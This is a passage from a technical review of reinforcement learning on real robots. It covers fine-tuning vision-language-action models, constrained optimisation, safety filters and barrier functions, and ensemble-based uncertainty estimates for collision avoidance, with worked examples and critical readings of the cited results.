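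Training the robot to imitate human corrections made it worse at the pool shot. A person who takes over the arm mid-stroke probably cannot show exactly how hard to hit the ball. The reward doesn't require such a demonstration, because it depends only on where the balls end up.

The times in the table mostly measure how long the robot was moving. The cube task took 8,000 steps at ten a second, or 13 minutes of movement, so the 14 minutes listed leave almost no time for resetting the scene or updating the networks. A robot that fails one time in 20 would still succeed in all 30 attempts about 21 per cent of the time. Perfect scores on all eight tasks make an average failure rate that high very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about any single task.

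### Moving objects and slow models

A large model can take so long to compute an action that the scene has changed by the time the robot moves. In three of the four tasks in a follow-up study, *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), the delay was 167 milliseconds, long enough for an object travelling at 30 centimetres a second to move five centimetres. The large model therefore proposed its next actions while the robot was still carrying out the previous ones. A small network, which runs almost instantly, then corrected the proposed actions using the latest camera image.

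Each method had at most ten minutes of practice per task, and nobody took over the robot during training. The results below count successes out of 30 attempts. "Delay handling" means the large model plans its next actions while the robot is still carrying out the current ones.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, delay handling | EXPO-FT, delay handling | Real-time version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
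| Pick a block off a turning plate | 19 | 22 | 24 | 30 |
| Balance a ball on a plate | 8 | 12 | 23 | 28 |
| Take an object from a moving arm | 10 | 22 | 27 | 30 |
| Kick a ball past a moving defender | 13 | 16 | 26 | 28 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42 to 97 per cent, is measured against the first column, where the delay lowers the results. The researchers had increased that delay by 100 milliseconds in every task except block picking. EXPO-FT with delay handling is a fairer baseline, and against it the average rises from 25 to 29 successes in 30 attempts. The real-time version still does better on every task, but the differences on individual tasks are small given only 30 attempts at each.

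### Faster than the demonstrations

Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, leave the large model completely unchanged during practice. They first train an additional network to compress the model's internal representation of the scene into one short list of numbers, the "RL token" of the title. A small policy receives this list, the arm's own position readings and the large model's proposed actions $\tilde a$, and learns to minimise

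$$\mathbb{E}\left[-Q_\phi(x,a) + \beta\,\|a - \tilde a\|^2\right]$$

Here $x$ stands for the list and the position readings. The first term favours actions that the critic scores highly. The second penalises the policy for departing from the large model's proposal, which keeps early practice close to sensible behaviour. In this formula $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so unlike the fixed range in EXPO-FT, it does not strictly limit how far the policy can depart from the proposal.

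The robot practised only the hardest few seconds of four tasks: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a network cable and a charger. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts and produced 15 minutes to five hours of robot data. Success at the screw task rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The robot already did the cable and charger tasks well, but it became about three times as fast in their difficult phase. The total time was much longer than the amount of robot data. On the cable task, five minutes of data was enough to beat the alternative designs, but took about 40 minutes to collect.

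After training, half of the robot's cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had also found a technique nobody had shown it, pressing on the connector and wiggling it until it slid in. Going beyond the demonstrations is the main attraction of reinforcement learning over imitation, but it also makes the result harder to vet. Engineers can reject demonstrations that look rough before training, but they cannot inspect a technique the robot has not yet discovered. Pressing and wiggling suited this connector but might crack a more fragile one.

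### One session with the toy egg

In EXPO-FT's egg task, a person records 25 demonstrations before practice begins. In each one, the robot arm slides a spatula under a 3D-printed fried egg and flips it in the pan. The large model learns from these demonstrations until it succeeds about half the time.

Each practice attempt starts with the arm returning to its starting position, still holding the spatula. Every 0.8 seconds, the robot chooses a new action chunk from its 16 candidates. The operator watches with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in any direction, and can push it to override the policy immediately. The system then stores the operator's actions in place of the overridden ones and leaves the rest of the chunk unchanged.

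A program determines whether each attempt succeeded. It records which way up the egg was at the start, checks for yolk-coloured pixels inside the pan, and gives a reward of 1 if the egg has turned over and is still in the pan. Dong and colleagues report that their detectors are right more than 95 per cent of the time. For the final evaluation, a person judged every attempt. The networks update between attempts, and the robot starts again from wherever the egg landed. The operator resets the scene only if the egg leaves the pan.

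The operator took over often at first and not at all by the end, after about 10,000 steps. In tests with half as many interventions, or none, the robot still succeeded in all 30 attempts but needed more practice. Human help therefore saved time but wasn't essential, at least for a robot whose mistakes could do little harm.

Other sessions require more human work. A person has to replace the balls on the pool table after every shot. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the operator also decides when to switch from the large model to the policy being trained, and labels the result. Amin and colleagues relied on people for labels, corrections and resets, which they describe as a limitation of their system.

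### Protection during training

HIL-SERL had the clearest physical limits. Besides the bounding box, it used a compliant, spring-like controller from SERL, an earlier Berkeley system. The controller limits the gap between the hand's commanded and actual positions. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a gap of at most one centimetre, the hand pushes with no more than ten newtons.

The newer systems depend more on the pretrained model's good behaviour and on the person watching. Xu and colleagues used no bounding box. Their operator could take over to speed up the learning of "contact-rich or safety-critical behaviors", and a penalty in their formula discouraged unusual movements. Amin and colleagues had an expert ready to step in during some attempts and let the robot make others autonomously. They found that pushing the model too strongly towards positive actions could make its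 movements overly aggressive, so they used moderate settings, which help prevent rough motion but do not cap the force.

EXPO-FT strictly limits how far a correction can depart from the large model's proposed action. If that action is dangerous, a small correction may not make it safe. Small corrections can also add up, because the actions are speeds. A correction of one centimetre a second, repeated for ten seconds, moves the hand ten centimetres from where it would have gone. Dong and colleagues chose smaller limits for precise tasks to keep the corrections stable, and did not present them as a safety measure. The real-time version had the same kind of limit but no human corrections, even though its robot moved quickly and in one task worked beside another arm.

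All four papers on vision-language-action models measure success, and most also measure speed, but none reports the number of collisions, excessive forces or broken parts during training. The results therefore do not show how well the precautions in the set-up prevented harm. EXPO-FT comes closest by recording how often the operator took over, but that figure includes both rescues from danger and help for a robot that was merely stuck. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers report both the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents. Methods that set a formal limit on harm need a similar count to compare with the limit.

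One of Xu and colleagues' tests shows why the final success rate is a poor measure of failures during training. They removed the large model's proposals from the small policy's input and retrained it on the cable task. The policy eventually performed as well as the full system, but it failed significantly more often during training. With a tough connector, those failures only wasted time. If one attempt in 100 had bent a pin, a training run of 400 to 1,000 attempts would have ruined between four and ten connectors. The published curves would have shown each one as an ordinary failed attempt, if at all.

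## Limiting damage while the robot learns

Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that robots seldom learn under a stated limit on damage, and papers from 2026 still describe the problem as open. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues write that safety concerns and the need for large amounts of data largely confine reinforcement learning to tasks that engineers can simulate accurately or demonstrate well. They have a reason to stress the problem because they are proposing a remedy, but the practice sessions on real arms described above fit their account.

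The idea of a limit is much older than deep reinforcement learning for robots. Altman's book on the standard mathematical framework for it dates from 1999, and García and Fernández published a comprehensive survey of safe reinforcement learning in 2015. Some early methods gave strong guarantees for problems with few possible states, but Vignola and colleagues note that these methods do not scale well to continuous motion, which robot arms and cars need.

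### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose a robot can take a fast route that returns 10 points and crashes in 2 per cent of runs, or a slow route that returns 8 points and crashes in 0.1 per cent. The designers subtract a penalty $P$ for each crash. Training prefers the slow route only if

$$8 - 0.001P > 10 - 0.02P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P > \frac{2}{0.019} \approx 105$$

With a penalty of 100 the robot crashes in 2 per cent of runs, and with a penalty of 110 it crashes in 0.1 per cent. Nobody can tell from either penalty what crash rate the designers consider acceptable. The threshold also depends on the rewards. If the designers later raise the fast route's return to 12, the threshold rises to about 211, and a robot trained with the same penalty of 110 crashes twenty times as often.

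Now suppose the designers instead require that at most 0.5 per cent of runs end in a crash. If the robot takes the fast route in a share $p$ of its runs, the limit is

$$0.02\,p + 0.001\,(1-p) \le 0.005, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{0.004}{0.019} \approx 0.21$$

The best policy takes the fast route 21 per cent of the time and returns about 8.42 points on average. Each extra tenth of a percentage point of permitted risk would add about 0.105 points, which is about 105 points per crash. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit. It equals the threshold penalty, at which both routes score the same. Training with exactly that penalty would therefore favour neither route, and only the limit determines the 21 per cent.

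### The constrained Markov decision process

The general form of this problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step has a reward $r$ and a separate cost $c$, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

In the route example, the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the budget $d$ is 0.005. A policy that exceeds this budget violates the constraint, however high its reward.

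The limit applies to an average, however. If the cost measures damage and the budget is 1, a policy can meet it by doing no damage in 99 runs and 100 units of damage in the next. For this reason, Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, considers such limits unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses. Defining the cost as the number of unsafe steps, without discounting, partly answers this objection, because the probability of at least one unsafe step in a run can't exceed the average number per run. Keeping the average below 0.001 therefore keeps at least 99.9 per cent of runs free of unsafe steps. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, give a version of this argument for discounted costs.

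Safe exploration also requires every policy $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ that the robot runs during training to satisfy the limit. This is much harder because the robot has to satisfy it before it has the data to learn how.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is to let the training program set the penalty. After each batch of runs, a *Lagrangian* method compares the measured cost $\hat J_c$ with the budget and adjusts the multiplier:

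$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\right)$$

In the two-route example, the robot now learns in batches of 100 runs, with $\eta = 500$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that each batch crashes at exactly its expected rate. The robot begins on the fast route, and each batch raises $\lambda$ by $500 \times 0.015 = 7.5$, so it takes 15 batches to pass 105. By then the robot has crashed 30 times in 1,500 runs, when the limit would have allowed seven or eight. The robot then switches to the slow route, and $\lambda$ falls by 2 per batch until the fast route becomes the better choice again. Over a long period the robot takes the fast route in the correct 21 per cent of runs, but during every fast batch it crashes at four times the permitted rate.

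In 2017, Achiam and colleagues proposed *constrained policy optimisation*, or CPO, to avoid such violations. Like TRPO, it keeps each new policy close to the old one, but it also requires the new policy's predicted cost to stay within the limit. In theory, every update then respects the limit. Mestres and colleagues explain that the exact update takes too much computation, so practical versions use straight-line approximations of the reward and the cost around the current policy. The true cost can curve above the line, so the robot can still break the limit during training.

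Mestres and colleagues' own method allows for this error. Let $V(\theta)$ be the expected cost of a policy with weights $\theta$, minus its budget, so that negative values are safe. A change $\xi$ in the weights must satisfy

$$\alpha V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\xi\|^2 \le 0$$

If the policy is 0.2 below its budget and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the predicted cost may rise by at most 0.1 minus a margin that grows with the size of the change. Mestres and colleagues also derive how many runs the robot needs before each update for the next policy to be safe with a chosen probability. They tested the method only in simulation, on navigation and on a cart balancing a pole.

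### Learning to predict failure

A *safety critic* is a value function for failure instead of reward. In Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, it estimates the discounted probability that the robot will fail if it takes action $a$ now and continues with its policy:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

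$I(s)$ is 1 if the robot has already failed, for instance by falling or dropping an object, and 0 otherwise. The robot then chooses only among actions whose estimate is below a threshold. Nobody has to write down which joint angles lead to a fall, because a person or sensor only needs to recognise a fall when it happens.

The discount factor affects which dangers the critic can detect. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at 0.9, an action certain to lead to failure in ten steps scores 0.35, while one certain to lead to failure in thirty steps scores 0.04. A threshold of 0.1 blocks the first action and permits the second.

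The critic needs examples of failure to learn from, so Srinivasan and colleagues train in two phases. In the first, the robot practises a simpler task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. In the second, it learns the real task while the critic blocks risky actions. The critic is trained on runs in which it was already blocking actions, because otherwise it could rate a safe action as dangerous on account of the random actions that followed. On simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a five-fingered hand, Srinivasan and colleagues report substantially fewer failures than with earlier methods.

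*Recovery RL*, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, also learns from recorded data where the unsafe zones are. It adds a second policy used only to steer the robot away from them, and its tests included a surgical robot. In both methods, the learned danger predictor is unreliable in unfamiliar places, a weakness of such predictors that Kahn and colleagues identified in 2017.

### A torque limit that the robot earns

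Held and colleagues accept that a learning robot will sometimes break its safety rules, so they limit how hard it can hit when it does. A fixed torque cap would also do this, but a cap low enough for early training may be too low for the finished task, so they raise the cap as the robot's safety record improves.

Let $p_u$ be the probability that the policy breaks a safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from an object. If damage can occur only when the robot breaks the rule, and the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque cap $T_{\text{lim}}$, the expected damage stays below a limit $D_{\text{safe}}$ as long as

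$$p_u\,T_{\text{lim}} \le D_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose $D_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 newton-metre. The robot starts with a cap just below 1 newton-metre, so even a policy that breaks the rule every time stays within the limit. If the robot breaks the rule in 20 per cent of its first runs, and the program predicts that the next update could raise this to 25 per cent, the new cap is $1/0.25 = 4$ newton-metres. When the predicted rate falls to 10 per cent, the cap rises to 10 newton-metres.

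The prediction is deliberately pessimistic. Raising the cap lets the policy apply larger torques, and Held and colleagues count every action that exceeds the old cap, however slightly, as a possible violation. They report that their robot improved without exceeding the limit on expected damage. They also expect slower learning, because the policy has to adapt each time the cap changes.

The method's main assumption is that lower torque means less damage. This seems right for an arm that bumps into a vase, but an arm carrying a full pan could drop it if the cap is too low. The limit is also still an average. At a cap of 10 newton-metres, the robot breaks the rule less often than at 1, but each violation could do ten times the damage.

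### Keeping motion on a safe surface

Another approach changes what the policy's outputs mean, so that no output commands a move across the boundary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extend a method called ATACOM that does this. Write a safety rule as $c(q) \le 0$, where $q$ is the robot's position, and add an extra number $\mu$ that records how much room is left:

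$$c(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0$$

All pairs $(q,\mu)$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, and the policy chooses only movements along it. Differentiating gives $\dot c = -\mu\,\dot\mu$, so the speed towards the boundary is proportional to $\mu$. If $\dot\mu$ can't exceed 1 in size, an arm ten centimetres from its limit can approach at up to 0.45 metres per second, at one centimetre it can approach at 0.14, and at the limit it can't approach at all. (Liu and colleagues replace the square with a different function, because a positive and a negative $\mu$ describe the same position and this confused training.)

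In their hardest task, a TIAGo++ robot delivers a cup of water while a person reaches for things on the same table. A neural network estimates the distance between points on the robot and the person's body. The robot trained in simulation against recorded human movements and collided an average of 9.2 times in 2 million steps. At 30 steps a second, the rate used in their other arm tasks, that would be about one collision every two hours.

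The physical robot then ran the finished policy for 25 trials beside a real person. It had no collisions, and it delivered the cup without spilling in 96 per cent of trials, with sugar in the cup instead of water. Liu and colleagues call this 100 per cent safety, but 25 trials are too few to support that claim. A policy that collides in one trial in ten would still complete 25 without a collision about 7 per cent of the time. The person had been told to ignore the robot, and the system relied on motion capture because the method needs near-perfect perception.

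Liu and colleagues thought training a physical robot from scratch this way was still impractical. Learning on hardware has since become possible in some cases. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a robot that used ATACOM to fine-tune its air hockey skills on the real table. They also found that, near a boundary, ATACOM slows movement away from danger as well as towards it, so a robot that gets close has trouble leaving. Their version slows only movement towards the boundary, and it learned significantly faster in simulation.

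### Safety filters and barrier functions

One common design for a safety filter uses a *barrier function* $h(x)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action only if

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Let $h$ be a robot's distance from a wall and $\alpha$ be 2 per second. The filter then limits the robot's approach speed to $\alpha h$. At 0.3 metres the limit is 0.6 metres per second, so the filter reduces a command of 1.0 to 0.6 and leaves a command of 0.4 unchanged. If the policy keeps commanding speeds above the limit, the distance shrinks as $0.3\,e^{-2t}$. The robot is about four centimetres from the wall after one second and in theory never touches it.

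The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's measurements. If the sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by five centimetres, the robot will reach the wall while still moving at 0.1 metres per second. The robot must also be able to brake at 1.2 metres per second squared to stay within the speed limit from 0.3 metres away. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the same formula requires the robot to back away at 0.4 metres per second at that distance, which it may have no room to do.

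Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, deal with people by making sure that the robot can always stop in time. Ace, the table tennis robot, used the same principle, but its check left out the player. The policy chooses a target for the arm five times a second, and the filter runs 250 times a second:

1. It plans the next four milliseconds of movement towards the target, followed by an emergency stop.
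2. It computes all the space the arm could sweep through before it comes to rest.
3. It computes all the space the person could reach in the same time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm moves. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

The arm's joints turn at up to 2 radians per second and need a little over 0.2 seconds to stop from full speed. A hand could move about 45 centimetres in that time, so the filter keeps roughly that much extra distance when the arm is moving fast and less when it is moving slowly.

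Thumm and Althoff tested this on a simulated arm beside a simulated person, whose movements were recorded from someone walking up to a table and working with a wrench. Without the filter, about 20 per cent of the 6,000 episodes in a full training run ended in a dangerous collision, or about 1,200 collisions. There were none with the filter, and the policies trained with and without it both finished with a success rate of about 65 per cent.

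In about 10 per cent of episodes with the filter, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped. Thumm and Althoff count these contacts as safe, which is reasonable for a bare arm but not for one holding a knife. The proof also assumes that the system can measure the person's position to within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff had not yet tried the filter on a physical robot.

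### Learning the dynamics while staying within the limit

Thumm and Althoff's filter uses an exact model of how the arm moves. Several methods from 2026 are designed for robots whose dynamics are partly unknown. They learn a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and they treat uncertain predictions as dangerous.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that already meets the limit but performs poorly. Before each step of a run, their program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the run:

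$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot has used 2. If the estimate for the proposed action is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the robot goes ahead. If the estimate is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the cautious policy takes over. The estimate $\bar Q_c$ is raised wherever the model is uncertain, so the cautious policy takes over often at first and less often as the robot collects data.

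The new policy trains inside the learned model, where crashes do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives only the reward that the cautious one could be relied on to earn. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can earn more reward on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will make the model less pessimistic.

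Vignola and colleagues replace the added penalty with a check against many possible versions of the dynamics, all consistent with the data. They accept a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in every version. Suppose five versions predict collision costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the limit is 0.5. A method that checked only the average, 0.34, would accept the policy, but this one rejects it because of the 0.9. The method also requires each run to collect a minimum amount of information, which matters only when the most rewarding policy would teach the robot too little.

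Goodall's method sets a minimum probability of staying in the safe states throughout a run, rather than averaging over runs. It needs a simple backup controller and an *invariant set*, a region of states that the robot will never leave under that controller. At each step the program predicts what would happen if the robot took the policy's action and then switched to the backup controller. If the robot would probably return to the invariant set without leaving the safe states, the policy's action goes ahead. The permitted risks add up over a run, so keeping the total below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps means allowing only 0.001 per cent at each step.

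Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) learn the safety filter itself in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They train it inside the learned model and penalize it both for failures and for entering states where the model is uncertain. The robot then collects data under the filter, which improves the model, so the next filter can permit more actions.

| Method | Needed before learning starts | Tested on | Result during learning |
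|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy that meets the limit | Simulation; real race car, 5 runs of training | Limit kept; about twice the starting policy's reward on the car |
| Vignola and colleagues | A rough model with a known error bound, and a policy that is safe under it | Simulation; real race car, 3 runs of training | Limit kept; higher reward than the starting policy on the car |
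| Goodall | A linear backup controller and its invariant set | Simulation | No violations |
| Eisele and colleagues | A definition of failure and some initial data | Simulated cart-pole and walker | At least 100 times fewer failures than established methods |

In both race car experiments, a remote-controlled car chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind tyres. The task is difficult because the car responds with a delay. Vignola and colleagues measured collisions by the kinetic energy the car lost when it hit the obstacle. They also trained a version that checked only the average prediction, and it lost more energy in collisions during training, so the veto seems to have prevented real collisions. A limit on the average energy loss still permits an occasional bump, which matters little when the obstacle is a tyre.

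The proofs do not fully cover the cars. Vignola and colleagues prove safety for a Gaussian process, provided that the number of sampled versions $M$ satisfies

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-n\left(B^2/2 + \phi\right)}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error, $n$ the number of state variables, $B$ a bound on how wrong the initial model can be, and $\phi$ a number that grows as the required accuracy increases. If the inner bracket equals 2 and the robot has six state variables, a 1 per cent error probability requires about 750,000 versions, and every further variable multiplies this by more than seven. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice. On the car they used a group of neural networks, as did Wendl and colleagues. The evidence that these two methods work on hardware is therefore the eight training runs themselves.

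### What a limit requires and what it costs

Each of these methods needs a model, a safe starting policy or a precise description of the hazard, and a robot in a new place may have none of them. Vignola and colleagues argue that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, since nobody can certify any action of a completely unknown machine as safe. This seems right, and roboticists have more such knowledge than they did in 2017, because simulators now produce usable starting policies for many robots. Wendl and colleagues' car, for example, got its cautious policy from a simulator.

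But a starting policy's safety depends on the simulator's accuracy. If a team had used one of the ANYmal policies trained with the wrong motor models as its cautious policy, the fallback would have caused the accident it was meant to prevent. The theory covers this case by requiring the team to know a bound on the simulator's error before the robot moves.

How much safety constraints reduce performance depends on the task. Magliano and colleagues state that constraints usually slow learning and can lower the final result, partly because the most effective movements may be extreme ones. In Thumm and Althoff's main experiment, the policy without the filter learned slightly faster. In a second experiment, with the person placed directly in the arm's way, the unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later on. It never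 learned to reach the goal, whereas the filtered policy learned to go around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the unfiltered robot rarely got far enough to experience success. A filter probably helps whenever accidents cut practice short, as they usually do on a real robot.

Hazards that nobody has described are a more serious problem. A barrier function needs a distance to a known hazard, and a cost function needs a sensor or a person to register the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that engineers can't list every danger in a messy environment, so their robot learns from examples of failure. Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, and the robot has to fail somewhere to provide the examples.

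A filter can also be used with a large pretrained model. The filters designed by Goodall and by Thumm and Althoff check only the proposed movement, so the policy can be a vision-language-action model or a small network. None of the four papers on practising with such models on real arms set a formal limit on harm. A filter could have kept those arms away from people and stopped them from hitting the table. It would not have protected the pins of a network connector, because pressing on the connector was part of the task. Protecting the pins would require a limit on force, and someone would have to know how much force they can bear.

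## Estimating how uncertain the robot's predictions are

Several methods for learning within a limit switch to a cautious policy or reject a plan when a learned model is uncertain. They therefore depend on an uncertainty estimate that is high where the model is likely to be wrong. An ordinary neural network does not provide one, and some numbers that look like uncertainty estimates measure something else.

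### Noise and missing experience

Some uncertainty remains however much data a robot collects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian who may turn left or right. Even with unlimited recordings of people walking, the robot could not be sure which way she will go, because they do not show her intentions. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, falls with more data, so it is high when a robot meets its first electric scooter and very low after a few hundred.

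A network can be confident about something it has never seen because training only constrains its output near the training data. Suppose a collision predictor is trained in a white room with dark furniture. It computes a score of $20d - 6$, where $d$ is the share of dark pixels ahead, and converts it to a probability. A view that is half dark gives a 98 per cent chance of collision, and one that is a tenth dark gives 2 per cent, which fits the data well. A bare white wall has no dark pixels, so the predictor gives a 0.2 per cent chance of collision, its most confident prediction that the way is clear. Many other formulas that fit the same data would have flagged the wall.

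A network can also output a variance alongside its prediction, but Kahn and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem because the network learns the variance from the same training examples. The variance therefore reflects the noise in those examples and may not be high for unfamiliar images.

### Ensembles and dropout

Kahn and colleagues instead train several networks and measure how much they disagree. They use *bootstrapping*, a standard statistical technique:

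1. A program draws examples at random from the robot's recordings, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the original dataset. Some examples appear several times, and about 37 per cent do not appear at all.
2. A network with random starting weights trains on this sample.
3. The program repeats both steps for each further network in the group, or *ensemble*.
4. Given a new image, every network makes a prediction. The mean is the ensemble's prediction, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty.

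The networks mostly agree where data are plentiful, because they were all trained on similar examples. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are sparse, since each network's output then depends more on its starting weights and on which examples it happened to get.

The estimate is rough when the ensemble is small. The measured standard deviation is typically off by about a third with five independent networks and a tenth with 50. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only five on their physical robots, which had to plan in real time.

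They supplemented the ensemble with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units for each example. Engineers normally use it only during training, to stop the network fitting its data too closely. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving dropout on after training gives an uncertainty estimate that takes little computation. The network processes the same image many times with different units switched off, and the spread of the outputs serves as the estimate. Dropout alone tends to underestimate uncertainty. In Kahn and colleagues' combined method, each sampled prediction came from one network in the ensemble, with a random selection of its units switched off.

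### A collision cost that grows with speed

Their collision predictor is a small network with two layers of 40 units. On the quadrotor, it receives a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels and a planned sequence of velocities, and it outputs a score $f$. The logistic function $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns the score into the probability of a collision during the plan, which covers between 1.2 and 2 seconds. The risk-averse version adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean score first:

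$$\tilde P = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda_{\text{STD}}\sqrt{\text{Var}[f]}\right)$$

The planner then chooses the movement with the lowest cost:

$$C = C_{\text{task}} + \tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{COLL}}\,\|v\|^2$$

$C_{\text{task}}$ is the cost of missing the goal, such as a target speed, and $v$ is the robot's velocity. The collision cost grows with the square of the speed, as kinetic energy does, so a slow collision has a low cost.

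For example, with a mean score of −3 and a multiplier $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ of 2, the collision estimate is $L(-3+1) = 0.12$ if the networks nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they disagree, with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate rises to $L(-3+4) = 0.73$. Without the uncertainty term, both estimates would be 0.05.

To see the effect on speed, let the task cost be the squared error around a target of 1.6 metres per second and the collision weight be 5 (both chosen for illustration). Treating the collision estimate as fixed, the planner minimises

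$$(v-1.6)^2 + 5\tilde P v^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{1.6}{1+5\tilde P}$$

The best speed is about 1.0 metre per second when the networks' predictions nearly match and about 0.34 when they differ. A collision at the lower speed has less than an eighth of the energy of one at the higher speed.

The standard deviation must be added to the mean score before the logistic function is applied, because that function turns large differences between very negative scores into small differences in probability. If three networks give scores of −12, −8 and −4, their collision probabilities are all below 2 per cent and seem to agree. Adding two standard deviations to the mean probability gives only about 3 per cent, whereas adding two standard deviations to the mean score gives $L(-8+8)$, or 50 per cent.

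At each step, the planner compares a fixed set of manoeuvres, 190 straight lines for the quadrotor or 49 curves for a toy car. The robot carries out the first action of the best-scoring manoeuvre, then plans again. After each round of runs, the networks train on all the data so far. The robot therefore moves slowly at first, learns from gentle collisions and speeds up where the networks agree. This method needs no hand-designed safety controller, but it only penalises predicted collisions and does not forbid them.

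### Three tests of the collision predictor

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly past a single cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. Kahn and colleagues trained it five times with each setting, for 20 rounds of 20 flights. Without the uncertainty term, it approached the target speed but had high-speed collisions while learning. Adding the term made its collisions slower, but large multipliers on it also slowed learning and sometimes kept the quadrotor from reaching its best performance.

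Kahn and colleagues tested whether the quadrotor crashed more gently only because the extra term made it slow everywhere. They replaced the uncertainty with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the quadrotor perform worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but performance fell sharply. Raising the collision weight without using uncertainty didn't help either. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the ensemble identified risky situations, although they come from a simulation with 50 networks and one obstacle.

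The physical quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. It started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the program counted each takeover as a collision. Over five training runs per setting, the version with a multiplier of 2 had substantially fewer collisions than the version that ignored uncertainty, especially at high speed. But it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was worse.

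Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations for this loss. Their planner doesn't deliberately look for better strategies, so a cautious robot may settle for a poor one. The ensemble may also have overestimated the uncertainty, which would have kept the quadrotor slow even where it could safely fly faster.

The one-tenth-scale car had a target speed of 1.2 metres per second and front switches that detected collisions. It learned from scratch in about 15 minutes of driving and could hit obstacles at full speed. With the uncertainty term, it had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second during training and performed about as well at the task. After training, it avoided collisions in almost 70 per cent of its runs, both with and without the term.

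The car had only two training runs per setting. If the uncertainty term had no effect, both runs with it would still have fewer fast crashes than both runs without it one time in six, so the 13 per cent difference is weak evidence. The quadrotor result is more convincing because it comes from five runs per setting, where a complete separation between the groups would happen by chance only once in 252 times, but it covers only one obstacle. Neither physical test included the constant penalty, so we can't tell from them whether five networks were enough to locate the danger or only made the robot more cautious.

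### Steering away from unfamiliar pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues applied the same idea to a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a moving pedestrian. They used five networks with a memory of recent positions and ran each one 20 times with dropout, which took 32 milliseconds per decision. The vehicle chose among 11 headings by minimising

$$\lambda_v \text{Var}(P_{\text{coll}}) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}(P_{\text{coll}}) + \lambda_g\, t_{\text{goal}}$$

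where $P_{\text{coll}}$ is the predicted collision probability and $t_{\text{goal}}$ the estimated time to the goal. Speed does not appear in the formula. Lütjens and colleagues left it out deliberately because slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Their vehicle instead steers away from the directions in which its predictions are uncertain.

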